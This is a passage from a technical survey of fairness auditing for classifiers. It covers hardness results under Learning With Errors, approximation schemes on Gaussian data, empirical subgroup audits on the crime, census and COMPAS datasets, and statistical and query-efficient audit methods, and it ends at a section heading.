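The proofs that auditing is hard on arbitrary data arrange people's attributes in misleading patterns. Researchers have therefore studied auditing when the attributes follow a familiar distribution and only the classifier's decisions are arbitrary. They usually assume a standard Gaussian, in which each attribute independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. An auditor can then find, in polynomial time, a halfspace whose size-weighted gap is within any fixed amount of the largest. But under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient auditor can guarantee finding a halfspace with even a tiny fraction of the largest gap.

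### What the assumption provides

If the squares of a halfspace's weights add up to 1, its weighted sum of independent standard Gaussian attributes also follows a standard Gaussian distribution. The group's size therefore depends only on the threshold. A threshold of 0 (a homogeneous halfspace) gives a group containing 50% of the population, a threshold of 1 gives 16%, and a threshold of 2 gives 2.3%. Correlated Gaussian attributes can be handled the same way, because a linear change of variables makes them independent and maps halfspaces to halfspaces.

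Low-degree polynomials also approximate halfspaces well on Gaussian data and are efficient to fit. The best learning algorithms rely on both properties.

The Gaussian assumption suits some attributes better than others. A test score may be roughly Gaussian, but sex and citizenship are usually recorded as yes or no. A sum of many yes-or-no attributes can be roughly Gaussian if none of them dominates, but this doesn't help with a subgroup such as "woman and over 60", which depends on only two.

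### Why weak learning is not enough

The equivalence between auditing and weak agnostic learning is of little use on Gaussian data. A weak learner may return a group far less unfair than the worst one. On arbitrary data, boosting can make the learner accurate by running it repeatedly and giving more weight each time to the examples it got wrong. Hsu and colleagues point out that boosting fails for a learner designed for Gaussian data, because the reweighted data are no longer Gaussian.

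The same problem arises when an auditor reweights people to bring the base rate to 1/2. Suppose a classifier accepts everyone whose first attribute exceeds 1, about 16% of the population. To give accepted people half the total weight, the auditor multiplies their weight by 3.15 and everyone else's by 0.59. The attribute's bell curve then jumps by a factor of 5.3 at 1, so the learner's guarantee no longer applies.

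### Comparing groups of the same size

Hsu and colleagues avoid reweighting by comparing only groups of one size. Solving their identity for the signed size-weighted gap c, with w for the group's share of the population and b for the base rate, gives

c = (Pr[D = g] − wb − (1 − w)(1 − b)) / 2.

For groups of equal size, the subtracted terms are constant. The signed gap is then an affine function of the agreement Pr[D = g], meaning a constant multiple of it plus a constant. With a base rate of 30% and groups of 20%, the constant part of the agreement is 0.06 + 0.56 = 62%:

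| Group's acceptance rate | Agreement with the decisions | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58% | −0.02 |
| 30% | 62% | 0 |
| 45% | 68% | 0.03 |

The worst group has either the highest or the lowest agreement of all groups of its size. The auditor therefore runs the learner twice, once on the decisions and once on the reversed decisions. If both results are within 2ε of the best possible agreement, the more unfair of the two groups has a gap within ε of the largest.

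### Why a multiplicative bound on the learner's error fails

Many fast learners guarantee only that their error is at most A times the lowest possible error, for some constant A. This guarantee is strong when some halfspace predicts the decisions almost perfectly, but an audit also has to detect milder discrimination.

For groups of size 1/2, the constant in the identity is 1/2 at every base rate, so a group with gap c has error 1/2 − 2c as a predictor. If the worst group has a gap of 0.025, its error is 0.45. A learner with A = 1.2 may then return a group with an error of up to 0.54, which is worse than a coin flip. So it could return a group with no gap, even though the classifier accepts the worst group at a rate 5 percentage points away from the base rate.

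More generally, if the largest gap is c*, the identity guarantees only that the returned group has a signed gap of at least

A × c* − (A − 1)/4.

This is positive only when c* exceeds (A − 1)/(4A).

| Error bound | Largest gap must exceed | As a conditional gap, for groups of size 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 times the lowest | 0.0025 | 0.5 points |
| 1.2 times the lowest | 0.042 | 8.3 points |
| Twice the lowest | 0.125 | 25 points |
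| 10 times the lowest | 0.225 | 45 points |

Learners with a constant-factor bound exist for halfspaces of every size on Gaussian data, but Hsu and colleagues could not use them because no size-weighted gap can exceed 0.25, which makes a bound with a factor of 10 nearly useless.

### An approximation scheme for homogeneous halfspaces

A suitable learner exists for homogeneous halfspaces. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*, let the user choose a factor as close to 1 as desired. For any positive τ and ε, their algorithm finds a halfspace with an error of at most

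(1 + τ) × opt + ε,

where opt is the lowest error of any homogeneous halfspace. Since either a halfspace or its complement is right at least half the time, opt is at most 1/2. Setting τ = ε therefore gives an error of at most opt + 1.5ε, which is an additive bound. Hsu and colleagues conclude that an auditor can find a homogeneous halfspace whose conditional gap is within 2ε of the largest.

The sample size and running time are d^poly(1/ε), where d is the number of attributes and poly(1/ε) is a polynomial in 1/ε. For any fixed ε, both are polynomial in d, but the exponent grows as ε shrinks. Computer scientists call such a method a polynomial-time approximation scheme.

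The scheme builds on a learner for halfspaces with any threshold, which works in three steps:

1. Fit a polynomial of degree about 1/ε⁴ to the decisions, minimizing the squared error.
2. Measure how strongly the polynomial varies in each direction of the attribute space, and discard the directions in which it barely changes. At most about 1/ε⁶ directions remain, however many attributes there are.
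3. Try a fine grid of halfspaces that use only the remaining directions, and keep the one with the lowest error on new data.

The proof shows by contradiction that step 2 discards no important direction. Suppose a halfspace that uses a discarded direction predicted the decisions noticeably better than every halfspace that uses only the remaining ones. Some low-degree polynomial would then capture part of this advantage, and adding a small multiple of it to the fitted polynomial would reduce the squared error by more than is possible, because step 1 had already brought that error close to its minimum.

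To get the factor 1 + τ for homogeneous halfspaces, Diakonikolas and colleagues first find a rough solution with a constant-factor learner. They then run the three steps on people near its boundary, where most of the avoidable mistakes occur. They select these people with a random rule that keeps their attributes Gaussian.

Because the result is a halfspace, it can usefully describe a badly treated group. An older algorithm by Kalai and colleagues predicts decisions about as well, but it outputs a high-degree polynomial with an enormous number of coefficients, which would describe such a group poorly.

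Measuring unfairness only over homogeneous halfspaces can understate discrimination against smaller groups. Suppose a classifier rejects the 10% of people with the highest values of some weighted sum and accepts half of everyone else. The base rate is 45%, so the rejected group has a size-weighted gap of 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045. The homogeneous halfspace in the same direction contains this group and another 40% of the population. Its acceptance rate is 40%, so its size-weighted gap is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025.

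### Halfspaces of every size

For general halfspaces, the size-by-size search of Hsu and colleagues needs a learner that finds the best halfspace of a given size to within a small additive error. They had such a learner only for groups that make up 50% of the population. Searching n sizes takes about n times as much computation as one run of the learner.

The three-step learner has an additive guarantee for halfspaces with any threshold. However, it compares groups of all sizes at once, so it may return a nearly empty group when base rates are low.

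A simple change to the labels solves this problem without reweighting anyone. For each person, the auditor tosses a coin. On heads, the person's label is the classifier's decision. On tails, the auditor draws a random label that is 1 with probability 1 − b, regardless of the person's attributes. The share of people with label 1 is then b/2 + (1 − b)/2 = 1/2. The random labels are independent of membership in any group, so each group's covariance with the new labels is half its original gap. By the identity for a base rate of 1/2, a group of any size agrees with the new labels for a share

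1/2 + c

of the population. The most accurate halfspace is now also the most unfair one, and the attributes are still Gaussian. A learner with an additive error of ε therefore finds a halfspace whose gap is within ε of the largest. The auditor can estimate b from the sample.

In the earlier example of an employer who accepts 10% of applicants, the group with a gap of 0.02 matches the original decisions 86% of the time, compared with 90% for the empty group. On the new labels, the expected agreement is 52% for the group with the gap and 50% for the empty group.

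A faster learner appeared in May 2026. Tikhonov and Vasilyan (2026), in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*, replace the squared error with the logistic loss, which penalizes large values less severely, and add a term that keeps the polynomial from varying in too many directions. A degree of about 1/ε² is then enough. The running time falls from

d^O(1/ε⁴) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε⁶) to d^O(1/ε²) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε^2.5).

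The method also covers groups defined by any logical combination of K halfspaces, but it takes more computation. With the coin-toss labels, it can audit groups such as "high on exactly one of two indices", which no single halfspace can describe.

These algorithms are not yet practical. With ε = 0.1, and ignoring the constants in the exponents, the second term of the faster running time is about 10^316. With 18 attributes, a grid search over all halfspaces would need to check only about 10^18 candidates, and grid search remains faster up to roughly 300 attributes. The theorems establish how running time grows with the number of attributes, but they don't help an auditor with only a few attributes.

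### Learning With Errors

The limits on Gaussian audits depend on the difficulty of Learning With Errors (LWE), a problem that Oded Regev introduced. Its arithmetic is modulo a number q, so values wrap around like the hours on a clock. Someone chooses a secret list s of d numbers and publishes many examples. Each example consists of a random list x and a value y, computed by multiplying each entry of x by the matching entry of s, summing the products and adding a small random error. The task is to distinguish these examples from ones in which y is completely random.

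With q = 11, s = (3, 5) and x = (2, 7), the sum is 6 + 35 = 41, which is 8 modulo 11. An error of 1 makes the published value 9. Anyone could recover s from a few error-free examples by solving linear equations, but when the examples contain errors, the usual method combines the equations so often that the errors obscure the answer.

The assumption for auditing is that no algorithm solves LWE in time 2^(d^α) for any α below 1. Huang and Juba cite reductions by Regev and Peikert showing that a fast algorithm for LWE would also solve a well-studied problem about the shortest vector in a lattice (a regular grid of points). The best known algorithms for that problem take time exponential in d.

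### From a secret direction to a striped classifier

Gupte and colleagues, and later Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren, connected LWE to a continuous version with Gaussian data. In this version, x is a person's list of attributes, s is a secret direction, and y is the person's position along s plus a little noise, modulo a small number T.

Hsu and colleagues turn this into an auditing problem. Their classifier accepts a person if y is at most T/2 and rejects them otherwise. Accepted and rejected people then alternate along the secret direction in stripes of width T/2, with slightly blurred edges. If y is completely random instead, each decision is a fair coin flip. The base rate is 1/2 in both cases.

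With coin flips, every group has a gap of exactly zero in the population, but with stripes, some halfspace must have a gap. This follows from considering two halfspaces, one containing everyone above T/6 along the secret direction and the other everyone below T/3. Each person is in exactly one of them, except the people between T/6 and T/3, who are in both and lie inside an accepted stripe.

The signed gap is the average of g × (D − b), and the average of D − b over the whole population is zero. The signed gaps of the two halfspaces therefore add up to the band's contribution. Nearly everyone in the band is accepted and b is 1/2, so that contribution is about half the band's share of the population. At least one halfspace must have a gap of at least half that contribution. With T = 0.2, the band contains about 1.3% of the population, so one of the gaps is at least about 0.003.

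The proof allows T to shrink slowly as the number of attributes, d, grows. The gap in the hard cases can be as large as a constant times 1/(log d)^(1/2 + κ), for any fixed κ above zero. When d grows from 1,000 to 1,000,000, log d only doubles, so for small κ this gap falls by about 30%.

### Which guarantees the hard cases rule out

Suppose an efficient audit were guaranteed to find a group with at least 1/d of the largest gap. On the striped classifier, it would return a group with a small but positive gap, which a sample of polynomial size could distinguish from zero. On the coin flips, any group it returned would have no gap. An attacker could therefore solve LWE by running the audit and measuring the returned group's gap on new data. The same argument works for 1/d² or any other fixed power of 1/d, so if LWE is hard, no polynomial-time audit can achieve a multiplicative guarantee of 1/poly(d).

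Under an additive guarantee, whether the attacker succeeds depends on the size of the permitted error. If the error is half the gap in the striped case, the audit must still return a group with a measurable gap, and the attacker succeeds again. The attacker learns nothing if the error is larger than the gap, because the audit may then return any group. The hard cases therefore rule out an additive error of 1/(log d)^(1/2 + κ) but not a constant one.

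Accepting more complicated certificates does not make auditing easier. Coin flips are independent of all attributes, so no group of any form has a gap when the outcomes are coin flips. Any group with a measurable gap, halfspace or not, would therefore reveal the stripes.

Hsu and colleagues also prove that non-constructive audits, which return no certificate, are just as hard for both guarantees, because such an audit would directly distinguish stripes from coin flips. A regulator who wants only a pass-or-fail verdict therefore faces the same barrier as one who wants to know which group was harmed.

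The results for auditing look like the opposite of those for learning, because a constant-factor guarantee is achievable for the learner's error but not for the audit's gap. In the hard cases, the best halfspace has an error just below 1/2 and a gap just above zero. If its error is 0.49, a factor-of-two guarantee allows errors up to 0.98, which almost any answer satisfies. But if its gap is 0.005, an auditor must detect the stripes to find even half of that gap.

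Losing the multiplicative guarantee matters little in practice to an auditor with a fixed tolerance γ. If the auditor sets the additive error ε to γ/2, then whenever the largest gap is at least γ, the audit finds a group whose gap is at least half the largest. Only gaps below γ lack a multiplicative guarantee, and the auditor had already decided to ignore those. The main obstacle is the running time, since a tolerance of 0.02 would require ε = 0.01 and a running time with an exponent on the order of 10,000.

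A narrow range of additive errors remains open, those that shrink as d grows but more slowly than 1/√(log d). The best known algorithms reach an error of about 1/√(log d) in time d^O(log d), which is slightly more than polynomial. Tikhonov and Vasilyan report lower bounds of d^Ω(1/ε²) on the time needed for agnostic learning by algorithms that use the data only through averages. These bounds suggest that errors in the open range cannot be achieved in polynomial time either.

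### Homogeneous halfspaces are hard too

The argument with two facing halfspaces requires at least one of them to have a nonzero threshold, so it left open whether a stronger guarantee is possible for homogeneous halfspaces, for which the approximation scheme exists. In April 2026 Huang and Juba proved that no stronger guarantee is possible for them.

In the homogeneous halfspace that points in the secret direction, stripes alternate between accepted and rejected, starting from the center. Because the bell curve falls away from the center, each accepted stripe contains slightly more people than the rejected stripe beyond it, and these small surpluses add up. For narrow stripes without noise, the total gap is about T/20. With T = 0.2, the gap is 0.01, so the classifier accepts 52% of people on one side of the center and 48% on the other.

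Huang and Juba prove this with noise included by writing the pattern of stripes as a sum of sine waves, in which the slowest wave dominates. The gap is then at least T/(4π²), or about T/40, times a factor that stays close to 1 when the noise is much smaller than the stripes. The rest of the argument is unchanged.

| Family of groups on Gaussian data | Guarantee on the size-weighted gap | Polynomial time? |
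|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous halfspaces | Within any constant ε of the largest | Possible (Hsu and colleagues) |
| Homogeneous halfspaces | Within 1/(log d)^(1/2 + κ) of the largest | Hard (Huang and Juba) |
| Homogeneous halfspaces | At least 1/poly(d) of the largest | Hard (Huang and Juba) |
| All halfspaces | Within any constant ε of the largest | Possible with coin-toss labels and the learner of Diakonikolas and colleagues |
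| All halfspaces | Within 1/(log d)^(1/2 + κ) of the largest | Hard (Hsu and colleagues) |
| All halfspaces | At least 1/poly(d) of the largest | Hard (Hsu and colleagues) |
| Logical combinations of K halfspaces, K fixed | Within any constant ε of the largest | Possible with coin-toss labels and the learner of Tikhonov and Vasilyan |

"Hard" here means impossible if the assumption about LWE is true.

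### The lattice results of November 2026

New attacks on lattice problems could undermine that assumption. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of these problems, including certain versions of LWE. It applies to structured lattices, which have extra algebraic properties that make cryptography more efficient. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm exploits this structure and has an advantage only at extremely large sizes.

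The hardness results for auditing rely on plain LWE, which corresponds to unstructured lattices. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices, and no better classical attack on mainstream systems based on either structured or unstructured lattices. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. On December 3 the U.S. standards agency NIST said it remained confident in its own standards, but this has little bearing on auditing because NIST's lattice standards use structured lattices.

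CIRG also mentions classical attacks on structured lattices that take slightly less than exponential time. Even if someone extended them to plain LWE, a running time such as 2^(d/log d) would not contradict the assumption, which only excludes times of 2^(d^α) with α below 1, so the barrier to Gaussian audits would remain. A much faster quantum attack on plain LWE would remove the evidence that these audits are hard for quantum computers, but they could still be hard for classical computers.

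### Testing the Gaussian assumption

The Gaussian assumption matters when an audit finds no unfair group, because if the data are not Gaussian, the search has no guarantee and may have missed one.

Hsu and colleagues suggest testable learning as a remedy, citing work by Rubinfeld and Vasilyan and by Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari. The auditor first runs a test on the attributes. The test accepts Gaussian data with high probability, and whenever it accepts, the learner's guarantee holds with high probability, even if the data are not exactly Gaussian. The auditor only needs the features of the distribution that the learner's proof uses, so it doesn't have to prove that the distribution is Gaussian, which no finite sample can do. If the data pass and the audit finds no group with a large gap, the auditor can declare the classifier fair up to the permitted error.

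Such a test can compare the data's moments, which are averages of products of attributes, with those of a Gaussian distribution. A standard Gaussian attribute has an average of 0, an average square of 1 and an average fourth power of 3. With 18 attributes, there are about 7,300 moments with up to four factors. The number grows quickly with the degree, so a test that matches a high-degree learner needs a very large sample too.

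A yes-or-no attribute fails this test. If the auditor codes women as 1 and men as −1, and each sex is half of the population, the average is 0 and the average square is 1, as for a Gaussian. But the average fourth power is 1, while a Gaussian's is 3. An auditor whose data include sex would therefore have to reject the Gaussian assumption and could not use the guarantee to declare the classifier fair. Hsu and colleagues suggest studying conjunctions on well-behaved distributions, since they are more natural for auditing and their limited expressive power may permit stronger guarantees.

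## What audits of real data have found

Real data rarely fit the theorems' assumptions, so auditors use a fast heuristic, run an exact solver for several hours, or check every group on a short list.

### Regression as an auditor

In the earliest experiments, which used a heuristic, Kearns and colleagues (2018) trained linear classifiers to predict which of 1,994 U.S. communities had high rates of violent crime. They required similar false positive rates in every subgroup defined by a halfspace over 18 protected attributes. A false positive here is a community wrongly labeled as having a high rate of violent crime. They found that classifiers meeting this requirement could still make useful predictions. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment and added three datasets.

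| Dataset | Size | Prediction | Protected attributes | Error from always guessing the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | High violent crime | 18 | 30% |
| Law School | 2,053 | Passing the bar exam | 4 | 49% |
| Adult | 2,021 | Income of at least $50,000 | 3 | 50% |
| Student | 396 | Course performance | 5 | 47% |

On the Communities and Crime dataset, a classifier without fairness constraints had an error rate of 12%, and the worst subgroup that the auditor found had a size-weighted gap of 0.026. Training for subgroup fairness cut the gap to below 0.005 but raised the error rate to 16%. Further reductions in the gap required progressively larger increases in error, and error rates varied by nearly 10 percentage points across all tolerances.

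Each gap is weighted by the share of all communities that belong to the group and are peaceful. At a weight of 10%, the gap of 0.026 means a difference of 26 percentage points in false positive rates, and the gap of 0.005 means 5 points. At a weight of 1%, or about 20 communities, a gap of 0.005 allows a difference of 50 points. An auditor who ignored group size or used ratios might therefore have rejected the corrected classifier too.

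Kearns and colleagues also tested whether subgroup training was necessary by comparing it with a method by Agarwal and colleagues that equalizes false positive rates for each protected attribute separately. On three of the four datasets, single-attribute training left much more subgroup unfairness at a similar accuracy. On the Student data, it never brought the worst gap below 0.002, even though error rose by more than 3 points. Subgroup training brought the detected gap to zero while raising error by about 2 points.

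The Law School data were the exception, since single-attribute training made the subgroups nearly as fair as subgroup training did. Having few protected attributes does not explain this, because the Adult data have even fewer and showed a large difference between the two methods. So it seems an auditor has to check the subgroups to find out whether checking single attributes was enough.

These gaps are all lower bounds on the true gaps, because the auditor, a pair of linear regressions, was not guaranteed to find the worst group. On Adult, the training algorithm had still not converged after about 180,000 rounds. In a few cases, single-attribute training produced a classifier that beat the subgroup-trained ones on both accuracy and subgroup fairness, which could not happen if the heuristics solved their problems exactly.

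To test the auditor, Kearns and colleagues ran a version of the crime experiment with only two protected attributes, the percentages of white and black residents, so that they could check a grid of 400 halfspaces by brute force. At the start, the worst gap on the grid was 0.028, and 61% of the halfspaces had a gap above 0.02. Mostly white communities had higher false positive rates at first. By the seventh round, mostly black communities did, and the swings then shrank. After 1,301 rounds, no halfspace on the grid had a gap above 0.0028.

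This is good evidence that the heuristic works with two attributes, but much weaker evidence that it works with 18, where a grid of the same fineness would contain about 3 × 10^23 halfspaces.

### Exact search on census data

Němeček and colleagues replaced the regressions with Gurobi, a commercial solver for mixed-integer programs. They used five prediction tasks built from a 2018 census survey of California. To compare search methods, they treated people's true labels as the decisions, so the gaps measure inequalities in the population, such as who has a job, rather than the behavior of a trained classifier.

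On random samples of 50,000 people, the solver found the worst conjunction and proved that no other was worse. It found this conjunction within ten minutes on every task, though five minutes was sometimes too short. Halfspaces are harder, and the solver could not prove that it had found the worst one within its limit of 10,000 seconds. It still consistently found halfspaces with notably larger size-weighted gaps than those found by GerryFair, the software version of the regression heuristic.

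The comparison was somewhat unequal, because the solver often started from the group that GerryFair had found, so it could not do worse. Even so, a worse group is easy to verify by counting, and at any tolerance between the gap GerryFair found and the larger one the solver found, GerryFair would have passed data that contained a violation.

With the full datasets and a budget of 24 hours, the solver usually found groups with greater unfairness than the GerryFair heuristic did. A typical run was within 2% of its final value after a few minutes. In the slowest case, the employment data with 378,817 people, the solver took about 1.3 hours to overtake GerryFair.

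Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy would have picked out the same groups as the size-weighted gap, since the two measures always rank groups in the same order. The experiments confirmed this for conjunctions. For halfspaces, the two measures led to different groups, but only because the solver ran out of time. A conditional gap or a ratio could well have picked out other groups, because Němeček and colleagues set no minimum group size and relied on the weighting to keep tiny groups from ranking first.

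The experiments also show why the researchers prefer conjunctions to halfspaces. In the travel-time data, the worst conjunction was white women, while the worst halfspace was a weighted sum of 18 variables.

They also trained classifiers under a limit on the size-weighted gap in false positive rates. The solver adds a constraint only when it finds a group above the limit. Although some tasks had millions of possible constraints, it never needed more than 47.

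| Task | Protected attributes | Possible conjunctions | Average constraints, conjunctions | Average constraints, halfspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 1,229 | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| Travel time | 6 | 47,339 | 5.0 | 10.7 |
| Mobility | 11 | 11.6 million | 0.8 | 21.3 |
| Employment | 11 | 18.4 million | 22.5 | 15.9 |
| Public coverage | 12 | 56.0 million | 9.9 | 13.9 |

The resulting linear classifiers were only slightly less accurate than an unconstrained one. They met the tolerance of 0.01 on the 10,000 people used for training. On 10,000 new people, the classifiers trained on conjunctions exceeded it, mostly by less than 0.005. This is far better than the theoretical guarantee. For 56 million conjunctions and a sample of 10,000, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error bound of about 0.07, even for a classifier chosen in advance.

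GerryFair did worst on the public coverage data, where its classifier was less accurate and also exceeded the unfairness tolerance on the training data. It often took almost eight hours, while the solver had four.

The choice of measure and tolerance mattered more in correcting unfairness than in detecting it. On the mobility data, the unconstrained classifier already satisfied a tolerance of 0.01, so Němeček and colleagues lowered the tolerance to 0.005 so that the classifier would need correction. When they limited Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy instead of the size-weighted gap, it was hard to find any acceptable classifier in the time allowed. The discrepancy divides by the numbers of accepted and rejected people, which change during training, and expressing that with linear constraints takes extra variables for every person.

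### Bounds that hold for all groups at once

An exact search finds the worst group in a sample, but among millions of groups some will look bad by chance. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2024) gives error margins that account for the search. The method needs only the classifier's predictions on data not used in training. It works for most rates an auditor might compare, and measures each group's conditional gap from a target such as the overall rate.

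The margins come from the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate random error by resampling:

1. Calculate every group's gap in the data.
2. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the old one, with replacement, and calculate the gaps again.
3. Record the largest amount by which any group's gap rose, after scaling each group's change by a factor that depends on its size.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and take the value that only 5% of the recorded maxima exceed.
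5. Undo the scaling for each group, and subtract the result from its gap.

This gives a lower bound on each group's true gap. In large samples, all the bounds hold simultaneously with 95% probability, so an auditor can pick the most striking group from the whole list without invalidating its bound.

The scaling is necessary because gaps in tiny groups jump around so much that they would determine the maximum for everyone. The simplest choice multiplies each change by the square of the group's population share. Undoing it then divides by the same square, which makes the margins for small groups enormous. Cherian and Candès therefore use a gentler scaling above a chosen size, such as 1% of the population. Ignoring differences in variance between groups, the margins grow as follows, with the margin for a group of 25% set to 1:

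| Group's share | Ordinary random error | Simplest scaling | Gentler scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4% | 2.5 | 39 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 5 | 625 | 5 |
| 0.25% | 10 | 10,000 | 80 |

So the method never excludes a small group, but it provides almost no information about groups below the chosen size. That seems less misleading than reporting a small size-weighted gap, which an auditor could mistake for evidence of fair treatment.

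In simulations with a nominal confidence of 90%, all the bounds held simultaneously in 81% to 91% of trials, and the lowest figures came from samples of a few hundred or fewer. The method is also slow when there are many groups. With the gentler scaling, the quantity to maximize is no longer a simple sum over individuals, so the auditor has to check each group separately in every resample. This took less than seven seconds on a laptop for 1,275 groups, but it would take days for 56 million conjunctions.

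### COMPAS under two measures

Cherian and Candès applied their methods to the COMPAS data from Broward County. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, had defended it by comparing positive predictive values, the share of defendants labeled high-risk who go on to reoffend. They found with 90% confidence that this share is at least 1.87 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white defendants. By Northpointe's measure, a high-risk score did not overstate the risk of black defendants relative to white defendants.

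They next looked for all combinations of race, sex and age with a false positive rate more than 5 points above the average. They used a weaker guarantee than the simultaneous bounds, one that limits the false discovery rate (the expected share of flagged groups that are flagged wrongly) to 10%. They reasoned that wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly declaring it safe.

The procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, calculates a p-value for each group and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 50 groups and a limit of 10%, it flags the first ten if the tenth p-value is at most 10 × 0.1/50 = 0.02. A rule designed to avoid even one false flag would typically require a p-value of at most 0.002 for each group it flags. In a check on census income data, with 89 groups and 1,000 trials at each sample size, the share of false flags stayed below 5%.

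The audit flagged young black defendants, but also nearly every other group under 25, so age appears to matter as well as race. When Cherian and Candès repeated the audit on the same scores and defendants using positive predictive values, it instead flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25. Women rated high-risk reoffended less often than high-risk defendants in general.

### Small groups and false alarms

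Ferrara and colleagues use a separate test for small groups. If at least 30 people were accepted and at least 30 rejected, both inside and outside the group, they use a normal approximation. Otherwise they use a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every acceptance rate as equally plausible, then updates on the data. From the result they simulate many possible differences in acceptance rate between the group and everyone else, and report a violation if the middle 95% of those differences excludes zero.

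If a group of three people are all rejected in a population where half are accepted, the Bayesian calculation gives a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6%, that the group's true acceptance rate is above 50%. That is more than the 2.5% allowed on each side, so the test does not flag the group. The bootstrap p-values of Cherian and Candès would wrongly flag it, because every resample that contains any of the three shows a 100% rejection rate, which makes the gap appear to have hardly any random error. Their theorem rules out this case by assuming that no group is vanishingly small or has identical outcomes, but an auditor has to enforce that assumption by hand.

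Ferrara and colleagues trained one classifier on the COMPAS data and another on the Adult data, each with 20 random splits into training and test sets. They compared their tests with a fixed limit of 10 percentage points on the difference in acceptance rates. For one small COMPAS group, the gap exceeded the fixed limit in about half of the splits, but the test consistently found no violation. For a large group in the Adult data, the gap was under 10 points but too consistent to be chance, so the test found a violation that the fixed limit missed.

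They also plotted each group's size-weighted gap against its size. No single tolerance separated the statistically significant disparities from the others, because the weight grows in proportion to group size while statistical strength grows only with its square root.

Replacing the difference with a ratio would change little in these tests because they check whether two rates are exactly equal, and two rates with a difference of zero have a ratio of one. The choice of measure matters when the auditor tolerates some inequality, as with the 5-point margin in the COMPAS audit.

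Ferrara and colleagues describe no correction for testing many groups, so false alarms are still the weak point. The COMPAS attributes define up to 83 groups, and about four of them would show a violation by chance alone. The obvious remedy is to combine the Bayesian test for small groups with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for the whole list of groups.

### Separate disadvantages or an interaction

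An audit can show that black women have a low acceptance rate without showing why. Race and sex might each lower a person's chances separately, or the disadvantage might arise only from the combination, as Crenshaw argued it can. In *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (AIES 2025), Kanubala and Valera tested whether the usual measures can distinguish these cases.

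Since nobody knows the true sources of bias in real data, Kanubala and Valera simulated 10,000 loan decisions under each of five scenarios: no bias, bias from one attribute, bias from two attributes separately, bias from their interaction alone, and bias from all of these together. The size-weighted gap and three ratio measures were all close to zero without bias, and all were higher for two separate disadvantages than for the pure interaction. Kanubala and Valera conclude that the measures respond more strongly to disadvantages that add up than to intersectional discrimination.

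That conclusion is doubtful, because the scores also depend on how strong the simulated biases were, and nothing ensured that they did equal harm. Here is a comparison that does hold the harm constant, with four groups of equal size and illustrative acceptance rates:

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Lowest rate / highest rate | Largest size-weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
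| Separate disadvantages | 60% | 45% | 45% | 30% | 0.5 | 0.038 |
| Interaction only | 60% | 60% | 60% | 30% | 0.5 | 0.056 |

The ratio is the same in both rows, and the size-weighted gap is larger for the interaction. The simulation also does not match the definition it was meant to illustrate. Kanubala and Valera define purely intersectional discrimination as an interaction with no average difference by race or by sex, but an interaction that affects only black women also lowers the average for women and for black people, as the second row shows. The classifier that accepts exactly the black men and the white women does fit the definition, and all four measures detect it easily.

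Their broader point survives, which is that one number for the worst group cannot reveal the source of the disparity. An auditor who wants to know the source can calculate the interaction directly, as

black women − black men − white women + white men.

This is 30 − 45 − 45 + 60 = 0 in the first row and 30 − 60 − 60 + 60 = −30 points in the second.

Whether an audit finds an interaction between race and sex also depends on whether it uses differences or ratios. Suppose white men are accepted at a rate of 60%, and being black and being a woman each multiply the chance of acceptance by 0.75, so that black women have a rate of 33.75%. Measured by ratios, there is no interaction. Measured by differences, there is an interaction of 3.75 points in black women's favor, because subtracting 15 points for race and 15 for sex would give a rate of 30%. A court or regulator that treats intersectional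 discrimination as a separate wrong would have to decide which measure to use.

### Auditing with few queries

The audits so far all start from a complete table of decisions. An outside auditor may have to request decisions from the company one at a time, and the company may want to reveal as little as possible about its model. Ajarra and Basu (2026) study how few requests such an audit needs in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*.

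The auditor wants to measure the largest difference in acceptance rates between any two of k non-overlapping groups. One simple baseline is to reconstruct the company's model from its answers and examine the copy, which takes more queries for more complex models and amounts to stealing the model. The other is to sample people from each group and estimate the rates, which takes on the order of 1/ε² people per group for an error of ε.

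With the new method, ALeBi, the auditor sends the company pairs of people, one from each group, and gets back only the difference between the company's decisions on the two. ALeBi can need fewer queries than direct sampling because the auditor knows what type of model the company uses. Each answer rules out some of the possible patterns of differences, and the auditor next asks about people on whom the remaining patterns disagree. The number of queries grows at most as D/ε, up to a logarithmic term, where D measures how many different patterns that type of model can produce. With ε = 0.01, this is fewer than direct sampling needs if D is well below 100, ignoring constants. For some types of model, the number grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

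The method also works if a company falsifies some of its answers when the audit starts to look bad, as long as the company corrupts each comparison with a probability below one half.

The model is only partly protected, though. If the company accepts at least one person in a query and rejects at least one other, the differences reveal the decision for everyone in that query. Working out the whole model is still hard. Ajarra and Basu prove that choosing a limited set of queries that would identify the model is NP-complete, and in their experiments several different models still fit the answers after the auditor had an accurate estimate.

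An auditor can cover intersections by treating each complete combination of attributes as one of the k groups. This also covers all broader groups, as it does in differential fairness. But with ten yes-or-no attributes, each query would involve 1,024 people, some from groups with very few members. Because the measure does not weight groups by size, those few people could determine the audit's result. Weighting by size would prevent this. Using ratios could change the result again where acceptance is rare.

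### Multicalibration at Meta

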